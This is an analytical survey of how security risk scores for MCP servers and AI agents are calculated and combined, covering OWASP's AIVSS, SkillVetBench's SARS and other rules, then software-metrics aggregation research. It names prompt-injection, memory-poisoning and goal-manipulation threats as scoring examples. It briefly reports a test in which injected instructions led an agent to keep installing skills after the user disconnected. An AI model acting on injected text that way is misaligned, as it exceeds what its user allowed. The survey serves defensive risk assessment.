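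Version 1.0 of the MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS) limited how many points a server could lose in each category of flaw. A server with two high-severity findings still scored about 93 out of 100, which the documentation now describes as misleading. Version 2.0 removes these limits. It subtracts 25, 15, 5 or 1 points for each finding, depending on severity, then multiplies the result by a factor that falls as the number of severe findings rises. The factor is 0.50 with one critical finding and 0.25 with three or more. This makes the score far more sensitive to the first few flaws, but servers now reach 0 sooner.

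Under the rule in Guardmap's *Scoring reference*, the first critical finding removes 18 points, and each further one removes three quarters as much as the one before, or 13.5, 10.1 and 7.6 points for the next three. But the rule also caps the total deduction for critical findings at 42 points, and the first three already remove 41.6. The fourth therefore removes only 0.4 points, although Guardmap's own table lists 7.6, and a fifth removes nothing.

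The next table applies the four formulas to the example servers. The MSSS scores assume that each finding is rated high-confidence and that none is in the code that handles tool calls.

| Rule | Safest and riskiest possible score | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScanner | 100 and 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| cc_audit | 0 and 100 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| MSSS version 2.0 | 100 and 0 | 37.5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
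| Guardmap | 100 and 12 | 82 | 86 | 23 | 12 |

Only Guardmap's rule separates C from D, and D's 12 is the lowest score its formula can produce. A server with 25 findings (4 critical, 5 high, 8 medium and 8 low) also gets 12, although D has 180 findings. The rules also disagree about A and B. cc_audit's formula labels server B Critical for its eight medium flaws, but labels server A only Medium for its critical flaw.

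Fortinet's *Risk score calculation* prevents this kind of reversal by making the cap depend on the worst finding. It scores a device by adding points for each detection, up to a maximum of 2.5 if the worst detection is low severity, 5 if it is moderate and 10 if it is high. Low-severity detections alone can never outweigh a high-severity one made with high confidence, which is worth 5 points. But two high-severity detections made with high confidence reach the maximum of 10, so a device with two gets the same score as one with twenty.

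Palo Alto Networks' sum for individual agents has no cap, so only its labels saturate.

### When multipliers push a single threat to the limit

A score can also saturate before anyone combines it with others. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an open-source platform that collects reports of threats to MCP systems and scores each threat from 0 to 10. The score starts from a weighted average of four factors, each between 0 and 1: impact (weight 0.35), the attack's success rate (0.30), how long its effects persist (0.20) and how easy the attack is (0.15).

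The platform then multiplies the result by 1.20 for attacks that manipulate a model's reasoning, 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools, and 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. It converts the result to the 10-point scale and caps it at 10.

Shen and colleagues score direct prompt injection as an example, in which an attacker gives a model malicious instructions. The weighted average of the four factors is 0.855, and the multiplier of 1.20 raises this to 1.026, or 10.26 on the ten-point scale, which is capped at 10.0. The example assumes that the attack's effects last for one session. If they lasted indefinitely, the weighted average would rise to 0.905 and the uncapped score to 10.86, but the published score would still be 10.0.

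If all three multipliers apply, they combine to about 1.52, and every threat with a weighted average above 0.66 gets the maximum score. So the worst threats, those in the top third of the original scale, all get the same score. Organisations can change the weights or replace the formula.

### A union with a deliberate cap

Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues at Sola Security deliberately chose a saturating rule in *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026). They wanted AI assistants to give consistent answers to questions such as which storage buckets are riskiest. Their system scores each asset in an organisation's computer systems, such as a database, user account or storage bucket, from 0 to 1.

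The score must meet four requirements. It must stay between 0 and 1, more evidence of exposure or importance must never lower it, many weak signals must not outweigh a few severe ones, and an asset's importance may adjust its measured exposure but not replace it.

1. The system gives each misconfiguration a weight w according to its severity, and calculates c × (1 − ∏(1 − w)). This is a union multiplied by a cap c, such as 0.75.
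2. It counts the known attack paths to the asset, p, and calculates 1 − e^(−p/τ), where a larger τ makes the score rise more slowly.
3. It takes the higher of these two results, or a small minimum value if both are lower. Adding them could count the same weakness twice.
4. It multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how unusual the asset's configuration is, how much an attacker could reach from it, and how important its function and data are. A final cut-off keeps the score at or below 1.

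One example is a storage bucket that anyone can write to, where each upload starts a program. It has one high finding with a weight of 0.45 and one critical finding with a weight of 0.75. The first step gives 0.75 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.25) = 0.647. With one attack path and τ = 0.6, the second step gives a higher score, 0.811. The bucket is fairly important, so the system multiplies 0.811 by 1.14 and gets 0.925.

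Engelberg and colleagues argue for diminishing returns on practical grounds. They think the difference between one and three attack paths matters, but the difference between thirty and forty doesn't. They cap misconfigurations because a long list of them may only indicate poor housekeeping. Without the cap, a test machine with many local problems could outrank a production database that attackers can reach.

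However, diminishing returns have less effect on rankings than this reasoning suggests, because a union ranks assets in the same order as the sum of their intensities, which has no diminishing returns. Whether many weak findings outweigh a severe one therefore depends on the gaps between the weights. The baseline weights are 0.02 for low, 0.08 for medium, 0.35 for high and 0.70 for critical, so 15 medium findings outweigh one critical finding. With the more evenly spaced weights the team also tested, eight are enough.

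The cap doesn't prevent crowding either. With the baseline weights and a cap of 0.75, server C scores 0.747 and server D scores 0.750 after the first step. Scores now saturate at 0.75 instead of 1, which leaves room for higher scores for assets with known attack paths or high importance.

The team tested the system on a snapshot of one organisation's 131,625 resources from 15 vendors. Of these resources, 39,296 had at least one failed security check and only 8 had a known attack path. The team varied the weights, τ and the strength of the importance factor to see how the scores changed.

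The scores rose with more findings, and each finding added less than the one before, as the formula guarantees. In the comparison of weights, evenly spaced weights inflated the scores of assets with many minor problems, which made them harder to distinguish from assets with severe problems. In some settings, assets whose worst finding was medium scored about as high as assets with a critical finding. The team considers this legitimate when there are enough medium findings.

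An AI model also adjusted severities to fit each asset's circumstances. Among the resources whose severities it changed, the share with a misconfiguration score in the lowest band rose from 0% to 53% under the baseline weights.

The treatment of attack paths is harder to defend because the worked example and the tests use different values of τ. The worked example uses τ = 0.6, which gives a single path a score of 0.811. The tests use a baseline of τ = 7, which gives it 0.133, well below the 0.525 that one critical misconfiguration scores with the baseline weight and a cap of 0.75. With τ = 7 and everything else unchanged, the storage bucket would score 0.74 instead of 0.925, and its attack path would not affect the score.

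None of these tests compared scores with actual break-ins. Engelberg and colleagues call their evaluation "behavioral rather than predictive" and say they can't claim that attackers compromise higher-scoring assets more often. They also had data from only one organisation at one point in time.

### When saturation does no harm

Saturation is acceptable for some decisions. Someone deciding whether to install a server should reject both C and D, because a 91% chance of a successful attack is already far too high, and a tenth critical flaw wouldn't change the decision. If one break-in gives an attacker full control, more ways in may also add little damage. The union's flattening is then accurate, since a probability can't exceed 1.

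This defence is weaker for the capped sum, which flattens much earlier. With 40 points for each critical finding, it reaches 100 at the third one, when the union is only 0.78. It also gives 100 to a server with only 100 low findings, although the union is 0.63. A score of 100 can therefore mean a 63% chance of a successful attack or a near certainty, and even a buyer who would accept neither might want to know the difference.

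Saturation does the most harm when a team is planning repairs. Suppose D's developer fixes five of its ten critical flaws. The capped sum stays at 100, and the union still rounds to 100%. The intensity falls from 11.93 to 9.37, so the team can see that the work has reduced the risk but that most of it remains. A scanner that already calculates the union could also report the intensity, which requires no additional data.

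## How adjustments for agent capabilities compress scores

The same flaw can do more harm in an agent than in an ordinary program, because an agent can act on what the flaw exposes. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw is dangerous even in a passive reporting tool, but it is catastrophic in an autonomous agent that can read the database, interpret its contents and email them to a competitor.

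OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a flaw's CVSS score according to what the agent can do. This fills a gap in CVSS, but for capable agents it also removes most of the difference between the scores of mild and severe flaws.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

Huang announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 (*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). AppSec Adventures had said to expect version 1.0 in 2026 (*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025), but in July 2026 Westcott still described version 0.8, with the same formula (*AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, 2026).

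The assessor rates the flaw under CVSS 4.0 to get a base score, then rates each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural-language prompts directly drive plans and tool use |
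| Context | No information about its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and safeguards are weak |
| Opacity | Full records of each decision | No way to trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can take on different roles or cross between customers |
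| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | The agent can change its tools or write and run code |

The rest is arithmetic:

1. Add the ten ratings to get the factor sum, from 0 to 10.
2. Choose the threat multiplier. It is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical.
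3. Calculate the uplift: (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier.
4. Add the uplift to the base score.
5. Multiply by the mitigation factor, which is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Round to one decimal place.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a customer-service agent a message that makes downstream agents fail. The base score is 7.1 and the factor sum is 8, so the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25. Without mitigation, the score is 9.35, which rounds to 9.4. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, so the flaw moves from High to Critical.

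The default threat multiplier is 0.97, almost the same as the multiplier for active attacks. OWASP argues that attackers can often write an exploit for an agent in plain language, and that AI systems can turn a published description into a working attack by themselves.

### Why the differences shrink

Let k stand for (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier. Without mitigation, the score is

base + (10 − base) × k = 10k + (1 − k) × base.

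If everything else stays the same, a gap of one CVSS point therefore shrinks to 1 − k points. With a factor sum of 8 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, k is 0.776 and the gap is about 0.22. The next table uses the same threat multiplier.

| Factor sum | What remains of a one-point CVSS gap | Score of the mildest flaw (CVSS 0.1) | Lowest CVSS score that becomes Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
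| 5 | 0.52 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 9.5 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 0.1 |

In an agent with a factor sum of 8, every flaw is rated at least High, and the 100 possible CVSS scores from 0.1 to 10.0 map to only 23 AIVSS scores. With a factor sum of 9.5, every flaw is rated Critical.

The formula is equivalent to a probabilistic union. If base/10 and k were the probabilities of two independent events, the probability of at least one occurring would be the AIVSS score divided by 10. The formula therefore combines the flaw and the agent's capabilities as if they were two findings, each closing part of the gap to 10 that the other leaves.

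The adjustment therefore compresses scores by raising low ones much more than high ones. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, raising the factor sum from 1 to 9 raises the AIVSS score from 2.9 to 9.0. For a flaw that starts at 9.4, the same change raises it only from 9.5 to 9.9. OWASP calls agent capabilities a "force multiplier", which suggests the opposite pattern, with severe flaws gaining the most. Any scale that stops at 10 limits how much severe flaws can gain, but the large increases for mild flaws come from OWASP's choice of formula.

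### What the previous formula did

OWASP used a different formula in version 0.5, which TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates to 30 July 2025. The formula averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied that average by the threat multiplier and mitigation factor. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used this formula to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. Only eight reached the High band in any of the five system designs they considered.

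The next table applies both formulas to two of these threats. In the first, an attacker plants misleading text that the agent reads before the user authorises a payment. In the second, an attacker reuses an authorisation that the user has already given.

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Reused authorisation, one agent | 8.9 | 4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
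| Reused authorisation, several agents | 8.9 | 5 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

(Version 0.8 replaced one of the ten factors, goal-driven planning, with natural language. Rating the new factor could move these scores by less than 0.2.)

Under the old formula, planted text scored 0.9 points more than reuse with one agent, and the two threats were in different bands. The new formula reduces the difference to 0.1 and rates both Critical. But the old formula seriously underrated flaws in programs with no agent capabilities. Such a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 would have scored 4.8, or Medium. Version 0.8 prevents this by starting from the CVSS score and only adding to it until the mitigation factor applies.

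### OWASP's ten worked examples

OWASP illustrates version 0.8 with one scenario for each of its ten core risks for AI agents. All ten scenarios have a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective mitigation.

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
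| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and the AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. Of the ten scenarios, CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High.

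The scenarios show how the formula behaves on the kind of system it was designed for. They are not a random sample, because OWASP chose the risks that experts consider most important and most of the scenarios involve very capable agents. The results therefore don't show that 70% of flaws in real agents would be Critical.

The uplift hardly changes the order of findings in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP says it can reshuffle them significantly and tells security teams to use the AIVSS order to decide what to fix first. Cascading failures move above identity impersonation, and orchestration exploitation moves above tool misuse, with which it was tied. OWASP lists the ten risks in the order of severity that experts gave them. The first change agrees with that order, but the second contradicts it.

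Whether the order of findings changes also depends on how assessors rate the factors. The rating scale describes the agent as a whole, so every flaw in one agent would get the same factor sum. If the flaws also had equal threat multipliers and mitigation, they would keep their CVSS order, with smaller gaps and more ties. In its examples, OWASP instead rates some factors by their relevance to a particular attack, which can change the order but requires ten more judgements for each finding.

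### How the ratings inflate the uplift

Some of the example ratings count the same fact twice. In the tool misuse scenario, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score because an attacker could reach those systems through the agent. The same connection also earns a full point for the multi-agent factor. In the untraceability scenario, the flaw is missing or wrong logs, which also earn a full point for opacity.

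Other ratings describe the attack instead of the agent. For supply chain risk, in which an attacker plants code in a software library, the opacity rating of 1 is based on how well the attacker has disguised the library. These choices raise the factor sum, which compresses the scores further.

A small disagreement over one rating can also change the severity band when the CVSS score is low. In the goal manipulation scenario, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant towards inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the scenario a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's rating scale reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Giving it half a point would lower the score from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

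The ratings also need to stay up to date. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a change might affect an agent's risk. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them required a new assessment, a team would have had to rescore each flaw more than 15 times. Westcott also points out that the developer knows best how the agent works, while the organisation that deploys it decides how much freedom and access it has. Westcott's employer sells a monitoring product as an alternative, but both problems affect any score that depends on an agent's current configuration.

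### How mitigation shifts the whole scale

The mitigation factor multiplies the entire score, including the CVSS base. Partial mitigation therefore caps scores at 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical, and strong mitigation caps them at 6.7, so no flaw can be rated above Medium. The next table shows the effect for an agent with a factor sum of 8 and a threat multiplier of 0.97.

| CVSS score | Weak or no mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
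|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 5.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 8.0 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

For this agent, the quality of the safeguards affects the score more than the severity of the flaw does. Without mitigation, raising the CVSS score from 2 to 10 adds 1.8 points to the final score, while strong mitigation removes between 2.7 and 3.3. With strong mitigation, all ten of OWASP's examples would be Medium, with scores from 4.7 to 6.7.

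This could be reasonable if the safeguards work as well as the assessor thinks. OWASP requires strong safeguards to be validated and consistently enforceable, and sets the factor to 1.00 by default until an assessor demonstrates that a lower one is justified. However, the score depends heavily on which of three levels the assessor chooses, and a developer that rates its own product has an incentive to choose the lowest factor.

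OWASP set the minimum at 0.67 because it believes no safeguard can remove all the risk from systems that behave unpredictably. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, there is no evidence that strong safeguards reduce risk by a third rather than by a tenth or nine tenths.

### Why AIVSS gives no score for a whole system

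AIVSS rates one finding at a time, and OWASP tells users, "Do not average scores across findings," because the scores are not on an interval scale. OWASP also advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. A team with the ten example risks that followed this advice would have seven Critical findings and could not use the scores to choose between them.

The warning against averaging is sound, but the formula has a similar problem even if its results are never averaged. It adds ten ordinal ratings, which treats a full point for opacity as equal to a full point for autonomy, and then multiplies the total by a difference between CVSS scores.

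OWASP recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify the whole system. The committee considers the AIVSS scores, adds its own judgement, and rates the system High, Moderate or Low. This rating determines how much testing the system needs and who must approve its release. OWASP gives no formula for this step, so two committees with the same findings could reach different conclusions. OWASP is also working on decision trees to accompany the scores.

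A team that puts AIVSS labels into a combining rule anyway can get strange results. Suppose an agent with a factor sum of 8 uses example servers A and B, and each of B's eight medium flaws has a CVSS score of 5.5. AIVSS raises all eight to 9.0, which is Critical and worth 40 points each, so B's total rises from 40 to 320. A's total stays at 40 because its single flaw was already Critical. If B's flaws had a CVSS score of 5.0 instead, they would become High and B's total would be 120. Agent E would rate high on several factors but gets no AIVSS score, because the scanner found no flaw to start from.

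### A weighted average of capabilities

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) from the first section measures an agent skill's capabilities without starting from a flaw. It combines ratings from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- **Instruction fidelity risk:** how easily outside text can redirect the skill
- **Data gravity:** how sensitive the data is
- **Action irreversibility:** how hard the skill's actions are to undo
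- **Blast radius:** how far harm could spread
- **Chain amplification:** how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

For example, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* gives a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu the highest rating for instruction fidelity risk. In a test, an attacker injected instructions, and the agent kept trying to install more skills even after the user's program disconnected.

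Data gravity and action irreversibility have a weight of 1.5 in the formula, while the other three dimensions have a weight of 2. *SkillVetBench* explains that the first two often overlap with CVSS and that code scanners are least able to detect the other three. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

Because SARS is an average, it rarely saturates at the top. A skill is Critical only if it gets the highest rating on at least four of the five dimensions and is at most one level lower on the fifth. Of 1,299 evaluations on SkillVetBench's public leaderboard, 8 were Critical and 40 were High.

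The drawback is that low ratings can offset very high ones. For example, a skill that anyone can hijack with a line of text and that makes irreversible payments from its user's account gets 3 for each of the first three dimensions. If the harm stays with that one user and other skills don't make it worse, the skill gets 0 for the last two. Its weighted total is 15, which the formula divides by 2.7 to give 5.6, or Medium.

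SkillVetBench also publishes average ratings for malicious skills, grouped by type of attack, and for harmless ones. Applying the formula to these averages gives the following scores.

| Type of skill | Average CVSS | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.20 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 |
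| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 |
| No issue found | 0.00 | 1.67 |

SARS clearly separates malicious skills from harmless ones, by at least 3.4 points on average. Among the malicious types, however, its scores span a narrower range than CVSS scores and give almost the same ranking, with only the last two types swapped. Every malicious type also averages below 7.0, where the High band begins, so a gate that blocked only High and Critical skills would let through at least some of each type.

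SkillVetBench argues that the ranking is stable because the five dimensions are positively correlated. It reports no coefficients, but those calculated from its average ratings for the seven malicious types range from about 0.44 to 0.92, depending on the pair of dimensions. Seven averages are weak evidence about individual skills, whose ratings may be much less correlated across dimensions.

Its test of the weights is also weak, because weights of 1.5 and 2 are so close to equal that using equal weights can't change any skill's score by more than 0.67. With equal weights, the average memory-poisoning skill scores 6.59 instead of 6.65, and the windows-control skill scores 8.0 either way. Some skills would still move into a different band. For example, a skill rated 3 for instruction fidelity risk, blast radius and chain amplification, 1 for data gravity and 0 for irreversibility scores 7.2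 with the published weights and 6.7 with equal ones.

The choice of language model matters far more. On the same labelled set of skills, the average score was 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge, 5.06 with Qwen2.5-32B and 5.57 with Llama-3.2-3B. Newer models may agree more closely.

SkillVetBench reports SARS and CVSS scores side by side because a merged score would hide the cases where they differ. AIVSS merges the CVSS score with the agent's factor sum, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 in an agent with a factor sum of 8 scores 9.4, and so does a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 4. OWASP recommends limiting the agent's freedom when the uplift is much larger than the base score. Following that advice requires both numbers, but OWASP makes recording them optional. Publishing the CVSS score and the factor sum next to the AIVSS score would take no extra work,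 since the assessor has already calculated both.

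## Totals, averages, worst cases and rescaling: what software metrics research found

Software engineers were combining many small measurements into one figure long before anyone scored MCP servers. They measure code one function or class at a time (a class groups data with the functions that use it). But managers make decisions about whole files or systems, and bug records usually show which file a programmer changed, not which function. Researchers therefore tried many ways of combining these measurements on real code. They could also check the results against records of where bugs later appeared, which are usually not available for risk scores.

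Two of the most common software metrics are lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decision points in a function, such as "if" and "while", plus one. Most functions are short and simple and a few are enormous, so both metrics are heavily skewed. Lists of security findings are often skewed in a similar way. In server C, for example, 20 of the 36 findings are low severity and two are critical.

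### How the rules treat a skewed list

The next table applies several rules to the points of the example servers. The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average of the squared values.

| Rule | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 40 | 210 | 1,050 |
| Average | 40 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Median | 40 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst finding | 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
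| Root mean square | 40 | 5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The average makes server A look seven times as risky as C, although A has one critical flaw and C has two, along with 34 other findings. Repairs can also make the average worse. If C's developer fixes all 20 low findings, it rises from 5.8 to 11.9 because the remaining 16 are more severe. Mens (2016) warns in *Research trends in structural software complexity* that averages smooth out extreme values and are unreliable for heavily skewed data.

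The median is even less informative here. More than half of C's findings are low, so its median is 1 and would stay 1 even if all the rest were critical.

Mild findings can't lower the maximum, but D's developer would have to fix all ten critical flaws before it changed. The RMS falls between the average and the maximum, and fixing C's low-severity findings raises it too, from 11.0 to 16.5.

All of these rules except the total give C and D equal scores, because the others depend only on the mix of severities, which is the same in both servers. A score can separate C from D only if it also depends on the number of findings.

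### Why totals mostly measure size

A total does separate C from D, but it also grows with the amount of code, even if the quality stays the same. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) showed how misleading this can be. The study examined 174 classes from a C++ telecommunications system and recorded which had faults that caused failures in the field.

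El Emam and colleagues first tested each metric by itself, as earlier researchers had done, and found that four predicted faults. One was weighted methods per class, a total over all the functions in a class. An increase of one standard deviation in this metric multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. But the metric also had a correlation of 0.88 with lines of code. When they added lines of code to the model, the multiplier fell to 0.80, which was not significantly different from no effect. None of the metrics had a significant link to faults once the model included size.

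Later evidence is more mixed. El Emam and colleagues reanalysed data from another system, with 32 classes, and found several design metrics that predicted defects even after they controlled for size. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) tested seven metrics on 23 systems. Size consistently explained part of the link to defects for only one of them, the number of other classes a class is connected to. For most of the others, the result varied from system to system.

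Researchers also disagree about whether to control for size. Evanco argued in 2003 that adding size to such a model can make it internally inconsistent. Also, if a complicated design leads programmers to write more code, and more code contains more bugs, then controlling for size removes a real effect of the design.

Adding up measurements can strengthen their correlation with size. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) compared cyclomatic complexity with lines of code in 17.6 million Java functions and 6.3 million C functions. The correlation was moderate for single functions and higher when both measurements were summed for each file. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of nearly 1 for whole systems. In a 2014 paper that covered only Java, Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik suggested that aggregation was the primary cause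 of the correlation.

Total lines and total decision points rise together across files because both depend on the number of functions, even if the two are unrelated in individual functions. Suppose functions average 10 lines and 3 decision points. A file with 5 functions has about 50 lines and 15 decision points, and a file with 100 functions has about 1,000 and 300.

Averages can have a similar effect. In a 1984 study that Landman and colleagues reviewed, size and complexity were uncorrelated across 517 pieces of code. But when the researchers sorted the pieces into five groups by size and averaged the complexity within each group, size explained 94% of the variation across the five averages.

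The same problem affects comparisons between security scanners. If two scanners both report more findings for larger servers, their totals will correlate even if they detect unrelated things. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that either scanner measures risk. Comparing their results on servers of similar size would be a more convincing test.

Size can still matter to a buyer, because a larger server may give an attacker more to try. But someone comparing how safely two teams write code needs to adjust the number of flaws for the amount of code.

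### The Maintainability Index and its critics

The best-known attempt to give software a single quality score is the Maintainability Index, which Oman and Hagemeister developed in the early 1990s. A common version is

171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L,

where V is the average volume of a function (a measure of size that counts its operators and operands), G is the average cyclomatic complexity and L is the average number of lines. Higher scores are better.

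Because the formula uses averages, a few very complex functions can have little effect on the result when most functions are simple. Suppose a system has 99 functions with a complexity of 2 and one with a complexity of 200. Its average complexity is 3.98. A system with 100 functions that all have a complexity of 4 has an average of 4, and this difference in average complexity changes the index by less than 0.01. But a programmer could easily test every function in the second system, while the function with a complexity of 200 would be very hard to test.

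The Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy, criticised the index for this reason. Its researchers also objected that a low score doesn't tell developers what to fix, and that nobody could give a logical reason for the constants. The constants came from fitting a formula to experts' opinions, as did those in CVSS 3.1. Two of the three terms measure size, so much of the index reflects how long the functions are.

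### Ratings by the share of risky code

The consultancy's alternative, published in 2007, sorts functions into risk classes and calculates the share of the code in each class. Functions with a complexity of up to 10 are low risk, those from 11 to 20 moderate, those from 21 to 50 high, and those above 50 very high. The best of the five ratings allows up to 25% of the code to be in moderate-risk functions and none in the two higher classes. The middle rating allows up to 40% in moderate-risk functions, up to 10% in high-risk functions and none in very high-risk functions.

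Under this rule, the function with a complexity of 200 keeps its system out of the top three ratings, however many simple functions the system has. A limit of zero therefore works as a gate, but the other limits still allow dilution. If 1,200 of a system's 10,000 lines are high risk, the share is 12%, too high for the middle rating. Adding 2,000 lines of simple code lowers the share to 10%, and the system meets the limit without any repairs.

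A scanner could rate MCP servers similarly, by the share of their tools that have a critical or high finding. Developers could then improve a server's rating by adding harmless tools, unless the limit for critical findings were zero.

The result also depends on where the classes begin. Researchers at the same consultancy later took the boundaries from a benchmark of 100 systems. They ranked the functions by complexity, weighted each by its lines of code, and found the values below which 70%, 80% and 90% of the code lay. For cyclomatic complexity, these were 6, 8 and 14. The boundaries are easy to reproduce, but "high risk" code is then code that is more complex than about 80% of the benchmark, and it doesn't necessarily have more bugs.

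Serebrenik, van den Brand and Vasilescu object that neither the published thresholds nor the choice of benchmark systems is generally accepted or scientifically validated. They also point out that using thresholds means assuming a system is good if all its parts are good. This assumption fails for some properties of code, such as how deeply classes build on other classes. It also fails for agent E, whose three tools each pass a separate check.

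Fixed boundaries also create sudden jumps, since a function with a complexity of 10 is low risk and one with 11 is moderate. The Squale model reduces this problem by converting measurements into marks on a continuous scale. *Software quality metrics aggregation in industry* tests the model on Eclipse, a programming environment.

### What inequality indices add

Some researchers borrowed indices that economists use to measure income inequality. Serebrenik and colleagues observe that software metrics are often distributed unevenly, like income in the many countries where few people are rich. The Gini index is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person in a large population has all of it. Applied to findings, it measures how unequal their severities are.

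Servers C and D both have a Gini index of 0.63. Servers A and B both have an index of 0, A because it has only one finding and B because its eight findings are equally severe. The index therefore can't distinguish one critical flaw from eight moderate ones. Mens raises this objection to inequality indices in general but thinks the parts of a real system are unlikely to all be equally complex. An index of 0 is much more likely with security findings, because a small server may have only one.

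The Theil index also measures inequality. If x is the severity of a finding and m is the average severity, the index is the average of (x/m) × ln(x/m) over all findings. It is 0.80 for both C and D.

The advantage of the Theil index is that it splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. *Theil index for aggregation of software metrics values* proposes using it to compare parts of a system that different teams wrote or that use different programming languages. Suppose server C has a login component with the two critical and four high findings, and a search component with the ten medium and twenty low ones.

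1. The Theil index is 0.119 within the login component and 0.302 within the search component.
2. The login component has 140 of the 210 points and the search component has 70, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The weighted sum is 0.18.
3. The average finding is worth 23.3 points in the login component, 2.33 in the search component and 5.83 overall. The inequality between components is 2/3 × ln(23.3/5.83) + 1/3 × ln(2.33/5.83) = 0.62.
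4. The two parts add up to 0.80.

About 77% of the inequality is therefore between the components, which tells C's developer that the severe flaws are concentrated in one place.

The Gini index doesn't generally split this way. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) notes that the overall index can fall even when inequality rises within every group and stays the same between groups.

Neither index is suitable as a risk score, because both fall if a developer fixes all of C's medium and low findings, but also if every finding turns out to be critical. They are more useful as a supplement that shows where the worst findings are.

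### Which rules predict bugs

*Investigating the Impact of Metric Aggregation Techniques on Defect Prediction* (Abou Assi, 2015) compared nine rules for combining measurements, including the total, the average, the median and the Gini and Theil indices, on 12 releases of three open-source Java projects. Abou Assi used each rule to combine 12 measurements of functions into figures for whole files, then trained statistical models to predict which files would have bugs after release. Abou Assi tested each model on files left out of its training data.

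The total performed best in at least ten of the twelve releases. In version 1.6 of Ant, a tool for building programs, a model that used totals had an 84% chance of ranking a random file with bugs above a random file without any. The figure was 67% with averages, 58% with medians and 75% with the Gini index. Random guessing would give 50%. Using all nine rules together was generally no better than using the total alone.

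Totals did well even though they made the measurements more redundant. When Abou Assi summed cyclomatic complexity over each file, its correlation with lines of code rose by 14% on average. Totals may still have done well because larger files have more places for bugs, so size itself predicts them.

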